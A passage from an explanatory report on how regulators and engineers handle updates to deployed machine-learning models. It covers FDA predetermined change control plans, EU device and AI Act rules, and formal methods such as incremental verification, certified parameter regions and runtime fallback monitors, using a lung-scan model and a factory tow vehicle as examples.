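These figures conflict, because the two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, more than the 43 found for a longer period that includes both years. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, offer possible reasons. Public summaries leave out much of what manufacturers submit, and researchers disagree about which products count as AI devices and whether FDA's own list is accurate. The apparent fall from 16.7% in 2024 to 10% in 2025 may therefore come from different counting methods. But in every count, most new AI devices have no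 plan, and even 58 plans among 794 devices would be only 7%.

The number of authorised plans also doesn't show how many manufacturers have used one. One documented use is the second version of Fibresolve, the lung-scan software. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the plan was part of the device's original authorisation and used terms from FDA's earlier proposals. "Pre-specifications" defined what could change, and an "algorithm change protocol" defined how. One published update shows that the route can work, but not how often it does or how much time it saves.

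Public information about the plans is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and a protocol for 83%, but only 72% had all four elements they looked for. One element was a plan for telling users about updates. Where it was present, manufacturers most often relied on changes to the labelling or instructions (70%), and a third used messages in the software. A doctor who has learned which errors an old version makes could easily miss a change in the instructions.

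### Arguments about approval in advance

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it submits the device. Developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate the changes they will need. If a new scanner or an unexpected disease alters the inputs, the most urgent update may not be in the plan. One defence of this limit is that a regulator can't set a meaningful test for a change no one has described, and manufacturers can still request a review of an unplanned update. However, a 151-day wait may be too long for an urgent update. Freyer and colleagues want European authorities to specify the evidence and monitoring that changes outside a plan would need.

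They also report that the flexibility of US plans depends on what FDA is willing to accept. FDA decides case by case, and Baumhardt points out that it may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another. This makes FDA's decisions harder for manufacturers to predict, but the same update can carry very different risks in different devices, so a fixed list of acceptable changes would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Manufacturers can reduce the uncertainty by consulting FDA first, and if the two sides can't agree on a plan, FDA can still authorise the device without it.

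According to BioWorld's *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*, the medical device trade association AdvaMed also objects on legal grounds, calling the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for these plans. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, under the statute, the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval (the route for the highest-risk products) needs no supplement for a change that is consistent with the plan if the device remains safe and effective. FDA's recommendations about the number and type of changes are more detailed but nonbinding, so a manufacturer may propose something broader. FDA must still authorise the plan, however, and the manufacturer may prefer to follow the recommendations rather than argue about them.

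Dabek and colleagues say the low uptake may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and they suspect there are unidentified barriers. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the low uptake. Some manufacturers may not expect to make significant updates, and others may not want to design tests for changes they might never make. We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations is correct.

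The main concern for patients is that FDA approves the test but doesn't review the result before release. If the pass mark is too lenient, that affects every update under the plan. Manufacturers must document each change, and FDA recommends monitoring after release, but *AEGIS* warns that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because this isn't a reportable event. Approval in advance is therefore safest when the plan has strict tests and the manufacturer measures performance in use instead of waiting for reports of harm.

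### European law

In the European Union, an AI medical device can fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers medical devices in general. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI devices that need outside assessment under the MDR. Independent organisations called notified bodies carry out that assessment.

An update can trigger a new assessment under the MDR if it is a "significant change", and under the AI Act if it is a "substantial modification". According to Carvalho and colleagues, the AI Act's term covers changes that break compliance with its requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, except for changes that the provider defined in advance and included in both the first assessment and the technical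 documentation. This exception is intended for systems that continue to learn after they enter service.

Suppose a provider's documentation allows it to retrain a lung-scan model on new scans, as long as sensitivity stays above 90%. Retraining within that limit would not count as a substantial modification. Using the same model to diagnose heart disease would change its purpose, which would require a new assessment. Cases between these two are harder to judge. For example, if the new scans come from a scanner the documentation doesn't mention, the provider has to decide whether the documentation is broad enough to cover them.

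The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle some of these cases. Carvalho and colleagues consider the European rules vaguer than the FDA's on this point. A vague rule could allow more kinds of learning than a detailed one, but a provider that interprets it too broadly risks having an unassessed product on the market.

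The exception in the AI Act also doesn't remove the manufacturer's duties under the MDR. The concepts in the two laws don't match directly, so an update that the AI Act permits might still be a significant change under the MDR. According to Freyer and colleagues, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to leave their models unchanged after release.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the MDR, which would bring device law closer to the AI Act and the US system. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but say they can't accommodate open-ended learning. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where manufacturers could test adaptive algorithms under supervision for a limited time. A successful trial would not authorise the product for general use.

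Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit requirements that device law already covers to an equivalent standard, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Manufacturers must still follow the MDR in the meantime.

Hospitals can update some models they build themselves without a notified body's approval. The MDR exempts devices made and used within one health institution from the usual conformity assessment if no equivalent commercial product exists and certain other conditions are met. The proposed reform would let hospitals share these devices in some circumstances and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. Freyer and colleagues warn that models could then stay in routine use for long periods with less outside scrutiny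 than commercial products receive.

### Vehicles, aircraft and trains

US federal law doesn't require a vehicle manufacturer to get approval for each software version. Waymo's own Safety Board approves its releases. If there is evidence of a safety defect in cars already on the road, the federal regulator can investigate and oversee a recall, as it did with the school-bus fault. Because a company doesn't need prior approval, it can repair a fault quickly, but the public depends on the company's own tests until something goes wrong. The United States doesn't apply UN Regulation 156, an international regulation on vehicle software updates that other countries use.

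Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design and must approve significant changes to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. This closely resembles the distinction between locked and adaptive medical algorithms. A fixed model fits existing certification more easily because the authority can examine the version that will fly.

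Railways also assess systems before operation, as in the process Zeller and colleagues propose for driverless trains. An operator could meet the French requirement of equivalent overall safety with a retrained and tested obstacle detector. With online learning, the detector would change after the assessment, so the operator would need evidence covering every later version.

The rules and documents that matter most for updates differ in their legal force:

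| Rule or document | Status | What it means for an update |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C, United States | Binding law | A medical device change that follows an authorised plan needs no further submission |
| FDA guidance on plans for AI devices, August 2025 | Nonbinding guidance | Recommends what a plan should contain and which changes fit |
| Medical Device Regulation, EU | Binding law | A significant change can require a new conformity assessment |
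| AI Act, Article 43(4), EU | Binding law, with high-risk duties for medical devices delayed until August 2028 | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change defined in advance does not |
| Reform of the Medical Device Regulation, EU | Proposal | Would add change control plans to device law |
| French railway safety law | Binding law | A changed system must be at least as safe overall as its predecessor |
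| Zeller and colleagues' process for driverless trains | Research proposal | An independent assessor would review each new version before operation |

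## Could a model change continuously under a guarantee?

An authority that approved online learning would need evidence about parameter values that nobody has seen yet. Tests can't supply it, because each test measures one version of the model. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Researchers have used proofs to speed up the checking of each update, to approve a whole region of parameter values in advance, and to limit what a changing model can make a system do.

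### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region. For example, the region might contain every image in which each pixel's brightness is within 2% of its value in a given photograph, and the requirement might be that the network gives all these images the same label as the photograph.

Many networks contain thousands of ReLU functions, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The bend at zero makes exact calculation hard, so a verifier uses an approximation to calculate a lower bound on a score that must not be negative. A bound of zero or above completes the proof, but a negative bound may mean either that the network can produce a negative score or that the approximation is too rough.

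The verifier can then pick one ReLU and treat positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. Within each case that ReLU is a straight line, so the bound is more accurate. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, produces a tree of cases. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so the choice of which ReLUs to split matters a great deal.

### Reusing the old proof

An ordinary verifier starts from scratch after each update. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the tree of cases used to verify the old model. In the paper's small example, verifying the original model takes nine bound calculations, and so does verifying a slightly changed model from scratch. Starting from the old tree's five final cases reduces this to five calculations. IVAN needs only three because it also leaves out splits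 that helped little the first time.

The old proof only guides the search. IVAN uses the new parameters to recalculate every bound it relies on, so a poor starting tree slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They changed the networks by storing the parameters at lower precision and, in a separate test, by altering every parameter at random. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a fresh proof. A number below 1 means IVAN was slower.

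| Network | Neurons | 16-bit precision | 8-bit precision | Random 2% change | Random 5% change | Random 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
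| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The paper reports an average speed-up of 2.4 times for these classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS-XU, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The largest gain was on a hard problem, where the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But with random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh proof on four of the five classifiers. Retraining the tow vehicle's detector on pictures of coats could easily change some parameters by more than that, and the main experiments didn't include retraining on new data.

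*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* describes a 2025 successor called Olive. The paper reports tests on 1,445 problems from 15 networks, again for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Olive uses the old tree to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, and checks those first. This helps most when the update has introduced a fault, because a single counterexample proves that the network breaks the requirement. A second variant also explores less likely cases, in case the old tree is misleading. Olive and its predecessor both require the new network to have the same architecture as the old one and similar parameters, a restriction that *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes in its definition of incremental verification.

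Sometimes only the requirement changes, as when a factory wants the same detector to tolerate darker images. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers this case. Its method records combinations of ReLU states that an earlier proof ruled out and skips them in later proofs about the same network when certain conditions hold.

Differential verification compares two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* aims to prove that a pruned or retrained network behaves equivalently to the original. If both versions give the same label for every input in a region, the update has caused no negative flips there (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), but it has also corrected no errors. A developer would want such a proof for standing workers but not for the coats, where the update should correct errors.

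All these methods check an update after someone has made it. Even 1.7 seconds per property is too slow for a model that changes with every camera frame, so incremental verification suits batch updates.

### When the old proof still holds

Small enough changes need no new proof. Suppose only the last layer changes, as often happens in fine-tuning. Let s be the old proof's margin above zero, η the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer, and c the size of the weights that define the requirement. Ugare and colleagues show that the old proof tree still works if the overall size of the parameter change is at most

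s/(c · η)

With invented values of s = 0.6, c = 1 and η = 20, the limit is 0.03. The change can lower the score by at most 1 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which equals the margin.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a similar shortcut. The verifier gives each weight a range instead of a single value, and the result stays valid as long as every weight remains in its range. Wider ranges allow larger updates but make the proof harder. Developers can therefore choose the permitted changes before retraining.

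### Certifying a region of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, build a complete update method on this idea. Let θ be the current parameters and M(θ, D′) the change that some training method proposes after seeing new data D′. Let φ be a measure of error on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The update method is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

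E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over examples (x, y) from the old task. With δ = 0.05, the updated model must keep at least 95% accuracy on the old task whatever the new data contain. A method that never changes the model is also δ-safe, provided the model meets the limit to begin with.

A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region of parameter values, all certified to meet the requirement. If the region contains the current parameters and every update ends inside it, every update is δ-safe. To make the calculations manageable, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit. When training moves a parameter past a limit, the method sets it back to that limit. This correction, called projection, is fast enough for a vehicle to do after every training step.

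Because the guarantee holds for any D′, mislabelled or poisoned data can't push average accuracy on the old task below the floor. An attacker could still teach the model to ignore people who wear a particular badge, if such people are absent from the old task's data.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has parameters a and b, the requirement is a + b ≥ 2, and the current model is (2, 1). A developer certifies the box

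1.5 ≤ a ≤ 2.5 and 0.5 ≤ b ≤ 1.5

The smallest sum in the box is 2, at the corner (1.5, 0.5), so every point in the box meets the requirement.

| Proposed parameters | Sum | Meets the requirement? | After projection | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.8) | 3.0 | Yes | (2.2, 0.8) | 3.0 |
| (2.2, −0.3) | 1.9 | No | (2.2, 0.5) | 2.7 |
| (3.5, 0) | 3.5 | Yes | (2.5, 0.5) | 3.0 |

The update to (2.2, −0.3) would have broken the requirement, and projection repairs it. The update to (3.5, 0) was acceptable, but projection changes it anyway because it lies outside the box. If the setting (3.5, 0) let the model recognise a new kind of worker, the model may lose that ability.

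When a model learns several tasks in turn, its parameters must stay inside the certified region for each task. Suppose the model is now at (2.2, 0.5), and a second task allows a from 1.9 to 2.5 and b from 0 to 1. Both boxes permit only

1.9 ≤ a ≤ 2.5 and 0.5 ≤ b ≤ 1

The permitted area has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. Each further task can leave it the same or reduce it, so a model that keeps learning may eventually have almost no room to change. Developers who have kept some old data can calculate a new region around the current parameters, which may restore some of that room.

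### Finding a useful box

Real networks have too many parameters to check every corner of the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits for every number through the network. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network once. A search then enlarges the box while trying to keep the worst-case error below δ, and a final calculation certifies the result.

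The limits are often wider than necessary. If w lies between 1 and 2, then w − w is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of w as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer. In deep networks, the search may therefore allow almost no change to the early layers, which can prevent a repair just as freezing those layers can.

The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. In one run, the search kept finding larger boxes for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that let the model learn the next task best appeared early. Parameters that hardly affect the output can have very wide limits, which enlarge the box without helping the model learn.

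### How much data the certificate needs

The definition of a δ-safe update refers to an average over all possible examples, but developers have only a sample. For each of N examples, the interval calculation checks whether any parameters in the box could give a wrong answer. The share of examples that fail this check is the worst-case measured error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, certifies the box with confidence 1 − β if

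worst-case measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the safety allowance is 1.2 percentage points, so the worst-case measured error can be at most 3.8% to meet a 5% limit. With 1,000 examples, the allowance is 3.9 points and the maximum measured error falls to 1.1%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the variance. With the largest possible variance for this kind of error, the allowances would be 2.2 points for 10,000 examples and 7.1 points for 1,000.

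Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures. The tow vehicle's detector may miss at most 0.4% of kneeling workers. Showing this with Hoeffding's inequality would require a sample of about 94,000 kneeling workers, even if none of them failed the check. The 3/T rule requires only 750, and it also works here as long as every parameter setting in the box finds all 750.

The sample must not influence the choice of box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify data that training didn't use, but their published algorithm uses the same data set to train and to calculate the LID. To rely on the certificate, a developer would need a fresh sample. The method also saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them later. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it could save one every two steps for 200 steps, or 100 boxes. Dividing the 5% risk among them with a Bonferroni correction raises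 the allowance for 10,000 examples from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

### Experiments with certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split MNIST's ten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small network with two convolutional layers on the tasks in order. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. Averaged over 100 runs, the method's results were competitive with those of established ways to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. The method also gave a certified lower bound on performance, which the other heuristics lack. The team also tried storing 1,000, 5,000 or 15,000 old examples, and large stores greatly improved the results in the harder versions.

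The guarantee can limit how well a model learns a new task. In an ablation on two MNIST tasks, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary box. Fixing the 5% of parameters that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39%. When the developers had some data from the second task in advance, they could give more freedom to the parameters it would need, and accuracy reached 73% with 82.5% of the parameters fixed. Results varied widely between the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. The best result depended on knowing roughly what the next update would be, which developers must also know to include an update in a predetermined change control plan.

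The CIFAR-10 experiment used ResNet18, a much larger image network, but only its final part could change after the first task. Accuracy was again competitive. In the version where the categories stayed the same and the images changed, the certified floor was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved. The floor covers the worst parameters in the box, so a model with a low floor can still perform well, but a developer can claim only the floor in a safety case.

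The language experiments used commercial and open models that turn text into lists of numbers. The team left those models unchanged and trained only one layer on top. In the first experiment, which used five models, the team trained the layer to recognise hate speech in one data set and then updated it for five others. In the second, they trained it to judge the sentiment of English text and then of text in other languages. The updates sometimes sacrificed a little accuracy on the new task, and the certificates guaranteed a useful level on the old one. Since only one layer changed, the results don't show that the method can certify changes throughout a language model.

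### InterContiNet

InterContiNet, a method from 2022, also keeps parameters inside certified intervals. It starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until they meet an accuracy limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest region that meets the limit. They also add the finite-sample bounds and the use of stored or future data.

In the team's MNIST tests, InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse, which left little room for learning. The team attributes this to numerical instability and notes that the original InterContiNet work used learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Training on two MNIST tasks took 70 seconds with InterContiNet, 43 with the new method and 16 with ordinary training. The team that developed the new method ran these comparisons and chose the settings.

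### A changing model with a trusted fallback

Engineers can also leave the model's parameters unrestricted and control what the system does with its outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a runtime monitor switches between a learned controller and a simpler, verified one.

Let S be the set of situations from which the simple controller can always avoid a collision. For each command from the learned controller, the monitor calculates where the vehicle could be at the next check. If every possibility lies in S, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A vehicle that starts in S therefore stays in S. The argument doesn't depend on the learned parameters, so it holds however they change.

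For the tow vehicle, the simple controller could just brake. Let v be the vehicle's speed, a its braking rate, τ the time between checks and u the speed at which a person might approach. Then the gap ahead must be at least

(v + u)τ + v²/(2a) + uv/a

If the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and runs ten checks per second, it needs a gap of 1.3 metres to avoid hitting a person who is standing still, or 3.7 metres if the person is walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The larger gap makes the vehicle stop more often in narrow aisles and is still too short if the person runs.

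The monitor has to measure the gap with something other than the changing detector, such as the laser scanner. If it used the detector's boxes, an update could make both the monitor and the controller miss the same person. Some monitors also rely on measures such as the model's confidence, with thresholds that engineers set through testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that such thresholds provide empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

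A fallback also requires a safe action, such as stopping, which a tow vehicle can do but an aircraft in flight can't. A lung-scan model could refer difficult cases to a doctor, but no simple calculation can show which of its confident answers are wrong.

### The US Navy's continual-learning framework

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to combine monitoring with learning during operation. The researchers worked at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Lakehurst and wanted a vision system that could track activity on aircraft carrier decks.

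Several small networks classify each image, and a manager combines their answers, giving more weight to those it rates as more reliable. A separate network reconstructs the incoming image, and a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The runtime monitor can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. It also keeps a test set to check for forgetting.

Each classifier has an active set of parameters that learns from new data and a reserved set that stays mostly fixed. The active set replaces the reserved one only under these conditions:

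- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched off that requirement.
- The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old parameters fail the standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

This amounts to a series of small batch updates, with checks that can run automatically.

The experiments used rotated pictures of digits. A classifier trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. When the rotation increased by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which the paper describes as slower, retraining kept the system accurate well outside its original range. But the rotation in those trials increased by 5 to 20 degrees per step, so speed alone may not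 explain the difference. Each set had only three runs.

The manager's confidence tended to fall when accuracy fell, which is useful because the system can't measure its accuracy on unlabelled images. But the experiments used rotated digits, and the correlation may not hold for images from a carrier deck. The framework also includes a component to predict future performance and another to certify it, but the experiments covered only monitoring and retraining. Goodman and colleagues planned to test the other two components and to use images closer to the views from cameras already installed on carriers.

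### What each guarantee covers

| | Incremental verification | Certified region | Monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | An exact requirement for every input in a chosen region | Average performance on the old task, with a stated confidence | A limit on physical behaviour, such as a minimum gap |
| If the environment changes | The proof stays true, but real inputs may lie outside its region | The floor applies only to the old distribution | The limit holds while the assumptions about sensors, brakes and people hold |
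| Performance on new data | Covered only where someone has written a requirement for it | Not covered, and projection can reduce it | Not covered, and a worse model may cause more stops |
| Scale | Up to 9,508 neurons in the IVAN experiments | A small image network, and the last layers of larger ones | Doesn't depend on the model's size |
| Online learning | Needs a new proof after each change | Works if projection follows every step | Works if the monitor doesn't depend on the model |

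A certified average can hide a serious loss on a rare group, such as crouching workers. Developers would therefore have to certify a separate limit for each hazardous group and keep the parameters inside every resulting region.

Formal methods can sometimes be applied to larger systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites the verification of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. For very large models, it recommends verifying the interfaces and simpler parts around them, where engineers can state exactly what counts as correct.

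### What the safety case would still need

If the tow vehicle's detector learned during operation inside a certified region, with the laser scanner as a fallback, much of its safety case would still depend on people noticing changes and gathering new evidence.

| Part of the safety case | What the guarantees preserve | What would need renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and operational design domain | Nothing | Both, when the factory changes its layout, traffic or tasks |
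| Safety requirements | The old error limit | The limit and the region, if people meet the vehicle more often |
| Data checks | The old data, and the floor whatever the new data contain | Checks on any new data that support a claim about new conditions |
| Model verification | Average performance on the old task, and on each group with its own certificate | Tests of new conditions and of groups without a certificate |
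| Integration tests | Usually the running time, because the architecture is the same | Checks that rounding on the vehicle's computer keeps the parameters inside the region |
| Runtime monitors | Those that use separate sensors | Alarm thresholds for monitors that use the detector's outputs |
| Fallback | Tests of the scanner and brakes | Those tests, if speeds, loads or obstacles change |

In the worked update, the permitted miss rate for kneeling workers fell from 1% to 0.4%, so a region certified for the old limit would no longer have been enough. The team would still have needed the 750 new test cases, the hazard review and the repeated scanner tests.

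A certificate for workers carrying boxes could have helped, though. The first candidate for version 5 missed 14 such workers whom version 4 had found. If the limit for that group had been strict enough, projection would have moved the candidate's parameters back before testing. The team would then have had to check whether the corrected detector still recognised kneeling workers.
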